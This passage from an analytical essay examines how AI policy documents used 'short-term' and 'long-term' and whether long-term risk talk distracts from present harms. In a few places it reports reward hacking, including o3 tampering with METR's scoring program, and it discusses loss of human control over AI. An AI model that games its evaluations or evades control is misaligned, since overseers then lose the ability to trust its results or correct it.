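- Developers could build broadly superhuman systems whose goals do not fully match human values.
- Competition could force people to keep giving up what they value to avoid falling behind.

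Only the third item on the list requires broadly superhuman AI, and the first overlaps with the political threats in the malicious use report. Unlike the 2015 research agenda, the list makes politics and economics central to long-term concerns.

Dafoe wanted to start on long-term governance early, by building the necessary principles into institutions while "the stakes are relatively low". For instance, two countries may agree to share the benefits of AI when neither knows which will lead, but the leader has less reason to agree once it is clearly ahead. In slides from the Future of Life Institute (2019), he defined policy work as turning long-term goals into "concrete near-term policy actions". The abstract of one of his talks, in CISAC's *Governing the AI Revolution*, gives the deadline for solutions as "unknown, but plausibly impending".

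This is a reasonable case for studying the subject early, but Dafoe was very optimistic about institutions. He thought the right ones could radically reduce all four risks and perhaps eliminate them. Good institutions can give researchers more time to align a superhuman system, but they cannot guarantee success.

### Excluding, separating or featuring advanced AI

| Case | Date | Stated horizon | Place of advanced AI |
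|---|---|---|---|
| AI Now symposium and report | 2016 | Near term; about five to ten years | Excluded |
| Brundage and colleagues | February 2018 | Technology plausible within five years | Excluded, apart from brief remarks |
| IEEE | December 2016 | None | A separate chapter |
| OpenAI | April 2018 | None for AGI; about two years for the promise to assist | Main subject |
| Dafoe | August 2018 | None, but cites forecasts for 10 and 20 years | Main subject |

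The two groups that excluded advanced AI had different motives. AI Now's organisers wanted researchers to study the harm existing systems were doing. Many of the people who wrote the malicious use report were worried about advanced AI, but could set it aside to work with others who were not.

Both groups also gave their horizon in years, which makes it fairly easy to decide what to leave out. Nobody knew when advanced AI would arrive, so IEEE's committee, OpenAI and Dafoe defined their subject by what the systems would be able to do.

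## Did the documents mean the same thing by "long-term"?

Researchers and officials meant different things by "long-term". Russell, Dewey and Tegmark used it for AI that outperforms people at most cognitive tasks. White House officials used it for superintelligence, for research that takes years to produce results, and for trends in employment. In 2016 these differences were easy to miss because many experts thought very capable AI was decades away, so concerns about it were also concerns about the distant future. But a concern can be long-term in one sense and not another if capable AI arrives early, or if simple AI does severe and lasting harm.

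### How scholars defined the two labels

Miles Brundage's 2017 *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy* defined short-term issues as those "society is grappling with today", such as liability for driverless cars and biased algorithms. It defined long-term issues as those that would not exist, or would be much less serious, without far more advanced AI.

This definition uses dates for short-term issues and AI capability for long-term ones, so an issue can be both. Brundage listed automated surveillance as short-term, but far more capable AI would presumably make it much more effective, so it would also count as long-term. An issue can be neither if it has not caused trouble yet but could do so without better AI.

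In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) mainly argued that researchers working on the two sets of issues should cooperate. They described short-term challenges as "immediate or imminent" and longer-term concerns, such as broad superhuman capabilities, as "less certain". But how uncertain an effect is doesn't reliably show when it will occur. Losing a job, for instance, can lower a person's earnings for a decade, and the later losses are distant but not speculative.

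### Four dimensions in two labels

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, compared definitions like these and found that they mixed several questions. Carina Prunkl worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford and Jess Whittlestone at a research centre in Cambridge. They separated four dimensions:

- Capabilities: how advanced the AI is. A court can score defendants with a fairly simple program, but a system that redesigns itself would have to be far more advanced.
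- Impacts: when society feels the effects. A driverless car does its harm at the moment it crashes, while the collection of personal data may slowly change what people expect to keep private.
- Certainty: how well people understand the issue. The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, where nobody has set foot.
- Extremity: how large the effects are. Open Philanthropy explained that, other things being equal, it was more interested in developments that would affect more people more deeply.

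Prunkl and Whittlestone treated capabilities and impacts as two ways to read the labels, and certainty and extremity as motives for choosing one kind of research over another. All four are matters of degree, but even with only two values each, they allow 16 combinations. The usual labels describe about two of them. "Short-term" suggests current AI with immediate, well-understood effects, and "long-term" suggests advanced AI with distant, uncertain and extreme effects. Some other combinations are rare because the largest harms also tend to be speculative, but current AI with distant effects is fairly common.

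When people mix the dimensions, they can end up arguing about different questions. In 2016 Oren Etzioni, a member of the AI100 panel, used a survey of experts to argue that superhuman AI was not a threat to humanity, since few of them expected it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument for the danger did not assume superhuman AI was coming soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about how important the problem was and whether anyone could usefully work on it yet, which a forecast alone could not settle.

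Their scheme has gaps too. Its "impacts" dimension still combines when an effect begins with how long it lasts. If a biased program refuses somebody a mortgage, the harm begins that day but may hold the family back for a generation. The four dimensions also leave out how long research takes to produce results, which was one of the main things the White House meant by "long-term".

### The five main documents compared

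The table applies the four dimensions to the five main documents, with research payoff added and "date" standing for impacts.

| Document | Main divide | Other criteria mentioned | Year or period given | Where technical safety work falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 research agenda | Capability | Certainty, severity | None | Both parts |
| Amodei and colleagues | None (sorted by cause) | Certainty, severity | None | One list for all systems |
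| AI100 | Date | Capability | 2030 | Before 2030 |
| National Science and Technology Council | Capability | Date, certainty, severity, research payoff | General AI "very unlikely" within 20 years | Mostly short-term |
| Asilomar principles | Capability | Severity | None | Both, but mostly outside "Longer-term Issues" |

Several entries required judgement. The Council's row covers only its October report, because the Strategic Plan gave long-term safety its own subsection. AI100's panel stopped at 2030, which is the closest it came to a dividing line, though it didn't call everything later "long-term". The Asilomar principles outside "Longer-term Issues" count as short-term, although a few of them also concern very advanced AI.

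The documents most often separated short-term from long-term concerns by capability, but the Council combined it with almost every other criterion. It contrasted "longer-term speculative risks" with "less extreme risks already seen today", as if distant risks were always uncertain and severe. They often are, but an accident in a power grid run by ordinary software could be severe, well understood and possible now.

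Prunkl and Whittlestone cited the Council's report as an example of equating long-term concerns with general AI. That is a fair reading of its passage on superintelligence, but the Council also used "long-term" for research that takes a long time to produce results. It also reported that the State Department was watching AI's effect on "long-term employment trends", where the term refers only to a length of time.

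The last column shows that none of the five documents confines technical safety work to the long-term side. This is more surprising, because people often associate AI safety with superintelligence. *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence*, by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, even recommends some of the same research for both the short term and the long term. It calls for strong guarantees about how machine learning systems perform, first for existing systems and then for very general ones, where a failure could do more harm.

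### Six concerns across the documents

The next table shows how the same documents treat six concerns. "Set aside" means a document mentions the concern but leaves it to other work, and "undivided" means it covers the concern without assigning it to a period. "Not raised" means the concern is absent from the executive summary and overview for AI100, and from the executive summary and recommendations for the Council.

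| Concern | 2015 agenda | Amodei and colleagues | AI100 | Council | Asilomar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased decisions | Not raised | Set aside | Short-term | Short-term | Not named |
| Job loss | Short-term | Set aside | Both | Short-term | Short-term |
| Autonomous weapons | Short-term | Set aside | Out of scope | Short-term | Short-term |
| Reward hacking | Both | Undivided | Not raised | Short-term | Not named |
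| Loss of human control | Both | Undivided | Brief reassurance | Both | Both |
| Concentration of power | Not raised | Not raised | Short-term | Not raised | Both |

None of the documents treats biased decisions as a long-term concern, and two barely mention them. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark mentioned race, class and gender only when discussing how automation might increase income inequality. The Asilomar principles require explanations for automated court decisions and respect for people's rights, but none of them mentions bias or discrimination. The Council wrote much more about bias. It discussed an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, which found evidence of racial bias in a risk-scoring tool used by some American judges.

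Autonomous weapons were also a short-term concern in every document that classified them. This is understandable, since a 2012 US Defense Department directive already required senior officials to approve lethal weapons that choose their own targets, once before development and again before use. AI100's panel left weapons out because of its geographical focus, not because of timing.

Most of the documents treat job loss as short-term, but it doesn't fit entirely in that category. AI100's panel expected AI to replace tasks rather than whole jobs in the near term, and raised sharing the wealth from AI as a question for a later, unspecified period. Brundage classed "relatively small-scale worker displacement" as short-term, which suggests that large-scale displacement would not count as short-term. He also thought the most severe economic problems might come after the safety problems, which would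 reverse the usual order.

In January 2015, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark included reward hacking in both the short-term and long-term parts of their agenda, but in October 2016 the Council placed it in a chapter on making practical systems safe. The long-term version was still unsolved, but the Council had taken its account of the problem from "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which did not sort problems by time.

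The problem also predated the dispute over whether to call it short-term or long-term. Amodei and colleagues mentioned an experiment with a genetic algorithm, a program that improves designs by trial and error. It was supposed to produce a circuit that kept time, but instead it made a radio that picked up regular signals from a nearby computer. This happened without advanced AI, because the design could satisfy the measure of success in an unexpected way.

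Loss of human control appears as both a short-term and a long-term concern in three of the documents, but the word "control" covers different problems. In its chapter on safety, the Council reported experts' view that nobody should deploy a system without good reason to think it controllable, a requirement that applies to a delivery drone. In its passage on superintelligence, the Council described machines that people could neither understand nor control. An engineer could make the drone fully controllable and learn little about how to control a superintelligence.

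Concentration of power is the least settled of the six. AI100's panel, which was considering city life before 2030, wanted governments to check whether their policies "concentrate power and benefits in the hands of a fortunate few". The Asilomar principles split the subject, with a principle against undermining civic processes under "Ethics and Values" and one against developing superintelligence for a single state or organisation under "Longer-term Issues". In 2018 Dafoe, in an agenda about extreme outcomes, made AI-assisted totalitarian rule one of his main catastrophic risks from advanced AI.

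### When capability and date disagree

Suppose a government plans for the next 20 years. It could call a concern long-term because the concern requires general AI, or because it will arise after those 20 years. If general AI arrives within the 20 years, concerns about it would be long-term by the first definition but not by the second.

Under the White House's 2016 forecast, that chance was very small, and it hardly mattered which test officials used. Under the survey figures that Dafoe reported in 2018, it was about 25% over 20 years and 10% over ten. Brundage acknowledged the problem in 2017, calling his distinction "not very solid", partly because the issues he had labelled long-term might arise sooner than many people expected.

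In the long-term part of their 2015 agenda, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark expected sophisticated agents to manipulate their reward signals once AI systems became "very capable and general". In 2025, OpenAI's o3 tampered with METR's scoring program, a present-day case of reward hacking that closely resembled the problem they had classed as long-term.

Brundage's definition also changes over time, because "much more advanced than it is today" depends on when somebody reads it. A model that counted as much more advanced in 2017 may be an ordinary product by 2025. In its statement *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), the non-profit AlgorithmWatch objected to the attention that general AI and superintelligence receive, and argued that "highly capable models already demand urgent governance". For AlgorithmWatch, highly capable AI had become a present-day concern, and only AI beyond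 it was still long-term. The threshold in the 2015 agenda, outperforming people at most cognitive tasks, is vague but does not depend on when it is read.

The two tests can also conflict in the opposite direction, when AI is simple but its effects come late. Prunkl and Whittlestone asked whether unfair algorithms already in use could make inequality irreversibly worse. This concern is short-term by capability but long-term by the date and duration of its effects.

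### Severe harm from ordinary systems

Some possible disasters fit neither "short-term" nor "long-term" well. The undated University of Cambridge essay *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond 'near-term' and 'long-term'* gives several examples. Fake online personas that use language models could make it very hard for voters to know what is true. Accidents could kill many people if operators built machine learning into critical infrastructure. Biased algorithms, unemployment and the growing power of technology companies could together lock in extreme inequality. None of these requires human-level AI, but all are much larger than the typical short-term example of a faulty product or an unfair decision.

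The essay recommends more work on "mid-term" issues, meaning the possible effects of current research over the next five to 15 years. Its argument is based on the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology's effects are hard to predict early on and hard to change once they are obvious. A horizon of five to 15 years may be close enough for sensible predictions and far enough away to leave time for action.

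That is a good reason to study the period, but a third label does not remove the confusion between dates and other criteria. The examples stand out because simple AI could cause very large harm, as easily next year as in ten years. AlgorithmWatch went further and listed current, short-term, mid-term and long-term risks, but adding periods does not make the distinction clearer unless somebody explains what separates them.

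Prunkl and Whittlestone's approach works better here. Their chart has capabilities on one axis and impacts on the other, which leaves a separate area for lasting harm from ordinary AI. They placed most of their own research in that area and called the area neglected, so they had some interest in the conclusion. But the five documents support them, since none classifies bias as a long-term concern, however long its effects might last.

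### Is a rough label good enough?

Brundage still called the split between short-term and long-term a "useful preliminary distinction" because it reflected a common view that human-level AI was unlikely very soon but would transform society for a long time if it came. The labels also helped him give career advice. By dividing up the field, he could estimate that less than 10% of work on AI policy concerned highly capable future systems, and he concluded that an extra person could probably do more good in that area.

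A rough distinction is usually enough for this purpose. A lawyer who works on driverless cars and a mathematician who works on self-modifying programs know that they have different jobs without needing four dimensions to explain the difference. Organisations were harder to sort. Brundage suggests DeepMind, OpenAI and the Center for a New American Security for both short-term and long-term research, but this did little harm because a reader could apply to them for either.

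The labels cause more trouble when people use them to decide what matters now. A concern that is long-term because it requires very capable AI may still need attention this year if that AI could come early or the research will take decades. When the Council advised that long-term concerns should have little effect on current policy, it supported the advice with a forecast and an argument that the best policies would be almost the same either way. An official who remembered only the label would have had no reason to reconsider the advice when the forecast changed.

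Prunkl and Whittlestone recommended that researchers state which meaning they intend. "Risks from AI that outperforms people" and "risks after 2030" are only slightly longer than "long-term risks", and a reader can tell which of the two a new forecast would affect.

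## Did talk of long-term risk draw attention from present harms?

Reading about AI catastrophe does not seem to make people much less worried about bias, misinformation or lost jobs, but there is little research on whether talk of long-term risk took money, researchers or political attention away from those problems. Critics claimed between 2015 and 2018 that it had both effects, and neither they nor the people who answered them had much data.

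### Ng and overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng, chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, gave the best-known reason for not working on long-term AI risk. In an early 2015 interview, Jezebel's *The case against killer robots*, he said that overpopulation on Mars might be a serious problem in hundreds of years, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now". He thought some AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, but he did not know how to work productively on that either. By December he was using Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system to the Sun, instead of Mars in the comparison, according to the Future of Life Institute.

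Ng's argument about whether early work can succeed assumes that dangerous AI is very far away and that researchers can do nothing useful about it in the meantime. The second assumption looked weaker by June 2016, when "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" described experiments that researchers could run immediately. The first has since become harder to defend. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2024) reported that forecasts for the arrival of AI powerful enough to rival people for control were now often under ten years.

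In March 2016 Ng told a conference that he had no objection to committees on killer robots but did not want to sit on one, as Fortune (2016) reported. He was more worried about jobs. A year later he went further and said that hype about evil AI was whitewashing the much more serious problem of job displacement, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017). This claim of distraction fits the main documents poorly, because the 2015 research agenda discussed jobs and wages in its short-term part, and the White House had published a report on automation and jobs less than three months before Ng's 2017 remarks.

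### Crawford and Calo on deployed systems

In June 2016, a month before she co-chaired the AI Now symposium, Kate Crawford published *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem* in the New York Times. She wrote that warnings from people such as Elon Musk and Nick Bostrom had attracted millions of dollars and led to many conferences. She called this hand-wringing "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today", above all discrimination by machine learning systems that categorise people. She added that the loudest voices in the debate were affluent white men, but that for people who already faced marginalisation or bias, "the threats are here".

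People who rarely face discrimination can easily underrate it, so her point about who was speaking is a good reason to widen the debate. But it does not show that the speakers' fears were mistaken, and a machine beyond human control would endanger marginalised people too.

Crawford was right about the millions of dollars, since about $2.8 million of the Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants went to long-term projects and Bostrom's research centre. But the donors, Musk and Open Philanthropy, were concerned about advanced AI, so they might not have given the money to research on discrimination instead.

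In October 2016 Crawford and the legal scholar Ryan Calo argued more narrowly in *Nature* that fears about the future were distracting *researchers* from the risks of deployed systems. Hospitals and courts were already using such systems, but Crawford and Calo wrote that there were "no agreed methods to assess the sustained effects" on people. They proposed a "social-systems analysis", which would study a system together with the institutions and people around it.

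Boing Boing's *AI's blind spot* (2016) reprinted one of their examples. A machine learning program predicted which hospital patients would develop complications from pneumonia. It usually worked well, but it advised doctors to send patients with asthma home, even though asthma put them at high risk. The hospital automatically sent these patients to intensive care, so the training records rarely showed them needing further care, and the program treated them as low-risk. An engineer might never find this mistake without studying the hospital's guidelines as well as the data.

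The example is strong evidence that deployed systems need this kind of study, but it doesn't show that fear of superintelligence kept anyone from doing it. The error is also the kind of accident that "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had described four months earlier. Many speakers at the White House workshops, which Crawford and Calo had helped to organise, had wanted to concentrate on short-term concerns.

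### Preparation time and shared methods

People who took long-term risks seriously replied that preparation takes time. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell, answering Oren Etzioni, argued that even AI more than 25 years away could be worth attention. For example, if making very capable AI safe takes 30 years of research and such AI arrives in 40, the research has to begin within ten years. But nobody knew either number. Like the home-insurance argument of 2015, this one doesn't settle how many people should work on future AI while courts are already using biased software.

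Others replied that the two kinds of work shared methods. Dario Amodei said in an interview that the problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" mattered for both time horizons, so the distinction was unnecessary. Some problems do matter for both. A method that limits side effects could help with a cleaning robot and perhaps with a far more capable machine. But correcting the pneumonia program required knowledge of one hospital's admission rules, which would be little help in controlling a superintelligence, and a proof about self-modifying software does not help a defendant whom a biased program has scored unfairly.

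### Baum's two factions

Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, used the overlap to argue that nobody had to choose. Baum (2016), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* a few days before Crawford and Calo's article, proposed three kinds of work that would help with both horizons:

- **Norms:** AI researchers should aim to benefit society, where many aimed only to make AI more capable.
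- **Technical research:** Engineers might need to stop a military drone from killing civilians, and later to stop a superintelligence built for the stock market from attacking people. Both are unwanted side effects of a system built for something else.
- **Policy:** Governments needed closer links with AI experts, whom high salaries kept in private companies.

A longer paper, *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2018), called the two sides "presentists" and "futurists" and tried to explain their disagreement. Many futurists began with the principle that all lives matter equally, including future ones. Because there could be far more future lives than present ones, they looked for dangers that might affect all of them. Baum found it ironic that this principle of equality, which also underlies opposition to racism, led them to pay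 little attention to racial bias in present systems.

Researchers who focused on present-day AI wanted to work on systems they could test. They also feared for their field's reputation, which had suffered when earlier predictions of human-level AI failed.

Baum thought a more important division was between "societalists," who develop AI for its effects on society, and "intellectualists," who develop it for its own sake. The US National Science Foundation judges research proposals on both intellectual merit and broader impacts, but scientists often treat the impacts as less important. Baum rewrote Crawford's paragraph so that the distraction was the celebration of AI as an intellectual triumph. This offers another explanation for the neglect that Crawford and Calo described. Researchers may have ignored the effects of deployed systems because their field did not reward studying them.

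Baum's explanation of why present work would help later is also plausible. If AI researchers came to care about the social effects of current systems, that norm might last until the systems once considered a long-term concern arrived. Lawyers who studied self-driving cars would learn technical details they could use again.

Baum's proposals are weakest on funding and detail. A funder with one grant to give still has to choose between an audit of hospital software and research on AI shutdown. Baum suggested that governments could write rules general enough to survive changes in technology, such as a duty to choose the design that benefits society more. Such a rule lasts because it doesn't define what counts as a benefit, but the factions disagreed about exactly that. He also advised people to emphasise near-term AI, since researchers and officials were more interested in it. This advice suits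 presentists, and would suit futurists only if the benefits of near-term work carry over to long-term AI.

### Path dependence

In a 2019 paper on bridging short-term and long-term concerns, Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh gave another reason to connect the two. They wrote that technology can be strongly path-dependent, so that "decisions people face in the future might be heavily constrained by decisions made now" (quoted in Price 2023, *Big Bang, Low Bar*).

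Suppose courts throughout a country buy scoring software that nobody outside the manufacturer can inspect. If a legislature later requires inspections of all powerful AI systems, the courts will have to replace their software or ask for an exemption. Requiring inspections in the first contracts would have protected defendants immediately and made the later law easier to pass. In this case, people with short-term concerns and people with long-term concerns should both want inspections required from the start.

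Path dependence means that early decisions can matter a great deal, but it doesn't help predict which ones will. It can also work against the long-term side, because rules designed for scoring software might become established and then work badly for much more capable systems. It supports cooperation only on decisions that affect both periods, and a worker who loses a job this year needs help even if the loss has no influence on later AI.

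### A fixed or growing pool of attention

By the 2020s, many people called the two sides AI ethics and AI safety, although these names match short-term and long-term concerns only roughly. Häggström explained that more attention to AI safety could help or harm AI ethics, depending on how the total attention to both changes.

Suppose AI safety starts with 10 units of attention and AI ethics with 90. If the total stays at 100 and safety rises to 30, ethics falls to 70. But if publicity about safety makes people more interested in AI's effects generally and the total grows to 130, ethics rises to 100. Attention to ethics falls only when total attention grows by less than attention to safety does.

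Häggström cited early data suggesting that AI ethics gained attention and resources in 2023, after two open letters about extreme risks from AI. Much else changed that year, so the letters may not have been the reason. He also described a small experiment by Friedrich, reported in *More evidence x-risk amplifies action against current AI*, in which people who first read about AI safety concerns gave more support to work on AI ethics. Häggström is not neutral, since by his own account his work is mostly on the safety side.

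### Survey experiments on public concern

The best evidence about the public comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total, mostly Americans. Some participants read five headlines about existential risk, with short introductions. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. In the first experiment, Hoes and Gilardi asked participants what AI could cause. In the second, they asked how likely each outcome was and how large its impact would be. In the third, they asked all three questions.

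The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by roughly a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of *immediate* harms, compared with the control group. The adjusted *p*-value accounts for the many hypotheses tested, and researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as evidence of a real effect.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Change | Adjusted *p* |
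|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1–5) | 1 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability (1–5) | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability (1–10) | 3 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (1–10) | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1–10) | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1–10) | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact (1–10) | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven estimates are positive, whereas distraction would produce negative ones. The exception, a fall in perceived impact in the second study, narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance and did not recur in the larger third study. The paper's title therefore slightly overstates the result. The more careful wording in its text is that there was no *consistent* evidence of distraction.

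These experiments measured opinions soon after people had read a few headlines, so they cannot show the effect of years of news coverage. The rating scales also let people report high concern about every risk, whereas a legislature has to decide which bill to debate first. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, similarly says that the result counts against the idea that individuals are easily distracted, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

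Warnings about extinction may also be a poor way to hold the public's attention. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that harms closer to daily life, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health, raised more concern. Some of them work for campaign groups, which want to know what persuades people. If the findings are right, campaigners who fear extinction have a practical reason to talk more about present harms.

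### What safety researchers study

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, found that most AI safety papers are not about superintelligence, which suggests that long-term fears had not taken over the field. They searched two large databases in November 2023, followed references from 11 influential papers, and kept 383 papers after reading them.

The largest of the eight groups of papers dealt with noise and outliers, such as wrong training labels that cause a classifier to make mistakes. Other common topics were unclear system requirements and the difficulty of monitoring how a system reaches its decisions. The smallest group, undesirable behaviour, contained the papers on superintelligence, existential risk and systems that resist correction.

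The search was biased towards this result because it mainly covered peer-reviewed work and left out most preprints and all the online forums where people discuss long-term risks. Its search terms included "robust", which picks up a lot of ordinary engineering. Some research on present systems also doesn't address the harms that worried Crawford. For example, a classifier that copes well with noisy labels can still discriminate. The review is good evidence that published safety research is mostly about practical faults, but it provides little evidence on whether researchers neglected injustice.

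### Separate fields

Studies of collaboration show that AI safety and AI ethics are quite separate. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. Among the 4,564 people with at least two of the selected papers, 83.1% of co-authorships were within one field.

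Counting each shared paper as one step, 16.9% of pairs of a safety researcher and an ethics researcher were within five steps of each other. If the safety and ethics labels were shuffled and the links stayed the same, the figure would be 21.5%, so the gap is real but modest.

Roytburg and Miller also stressed that a few people connect the two fields, since the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between them. But the figure was 52.9% with shuffled labels, so most of this concentration comes from the shape of the network rather than the division. By their own classification, 51% of the repeat authors had written about both subjects. Their term for the divide, "schism", is therefore too strong for their data.

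Their totals give little sign that safety crowded out ethics. They classified 2,959 papers as purely about ethics and 2,874 as purely about safety. However, two of the 12 conferences specialise in ethics and fairness, which raised the ethics total.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, studied what AI ethics and AI safety papers said about each other's field. They collected 3,555 papers, about half from each field. A language model scored how far each paper engaged with the other field and combined the concerns of both, and the researchers checked some of its scores. They classed 95.4% of the papers as "disengagement". About 75% of ethics papers and 60% of safety papers never referred to the other field.

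Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define "disengagement" as a refusal to talk, but their scores cannot detect a refusal. For example, a paper on noisy labels may omit debates about justice because they have nothing to do with its subject.

Few papers attacked the other side, but ethics papers did so more often (1.48%) than safety papers (0.34%). This fits Häggström's impression that most calls for the other side to step back come from AI ethics. The difference doesn't show who is right, since a group that believes it is losing attention has more reason to complain.

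Separation between two fields also does not show that one distracts from the other. Two fields can ignore each other while both grow, or work closely together while one takes most of the money. None of this research isolates the effect of the 2015–2017 documents. The experiments took place in 2024, after ChatGPT and the open letters of 2023 had changed the debate, and the studies of papers count what researchers published without showing what they would have published otherwise. A proper test would estimate how much money and work would have gone to present harms without the documents.

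### The dispute since 2023

The critics' strongest argument now concerns how people set priorities. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), a paper for AlgorithmWatch, accepted that work on present accountability and long-term safety could in theory inform each other. It argued that this stops being possible when one side counts the loss of almost unlimited future generations, because even a 1% chance of that loss would outweigh any harm that affects only people alive today. A violation of somebody's rights could then never come first. The paper added that a focus on long-term risks suits AI companies, because work on those risks does not threaten current business models.

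This explains why cooperation might fail even where methods overlap, but it applies only to people who reason this way. For someone who sees a 1% chance that AI will kill everyone alive within a decade, that risk amounts to 80 million expected deaths among today's 8 billion people, without counting anyone unborn. Loi and colleagues answer that person better by arguing that the 1% is a personal judgement about something that has never happened and should not be treated like a measured accident rate.

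In 2023 *Nature* published an editorial asking people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". Huw Price, a philosopher who helped lead two Cambridge centres that study AI's risks, replied that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights, and he thought an acceptable risk to the whole species should be no higher than that. Dismissing the danger by that standard would require extraordinary confidence. But the principle only sets the point at which a risk deserves attention, not how much attention it deserves or what should receive less.

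Some of the anger is also about the labels. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) objects that "near term" belittles people who work on bias and inequality by implying that they are short-sighted. The term is also inaccurate, because those problems will last for the foreseeable future. "Long term" can sound self-congratulatory, and it is misleading if uncontrolled AI could do serious harm within ten years. Prunkl and Whittlestone's advice to say exactly which meaning is intended would fix the inaccuracy but do less about the insult. Someone already denied parole because of a biased system may reasonably resent any label that makes the harm sound like a future one.
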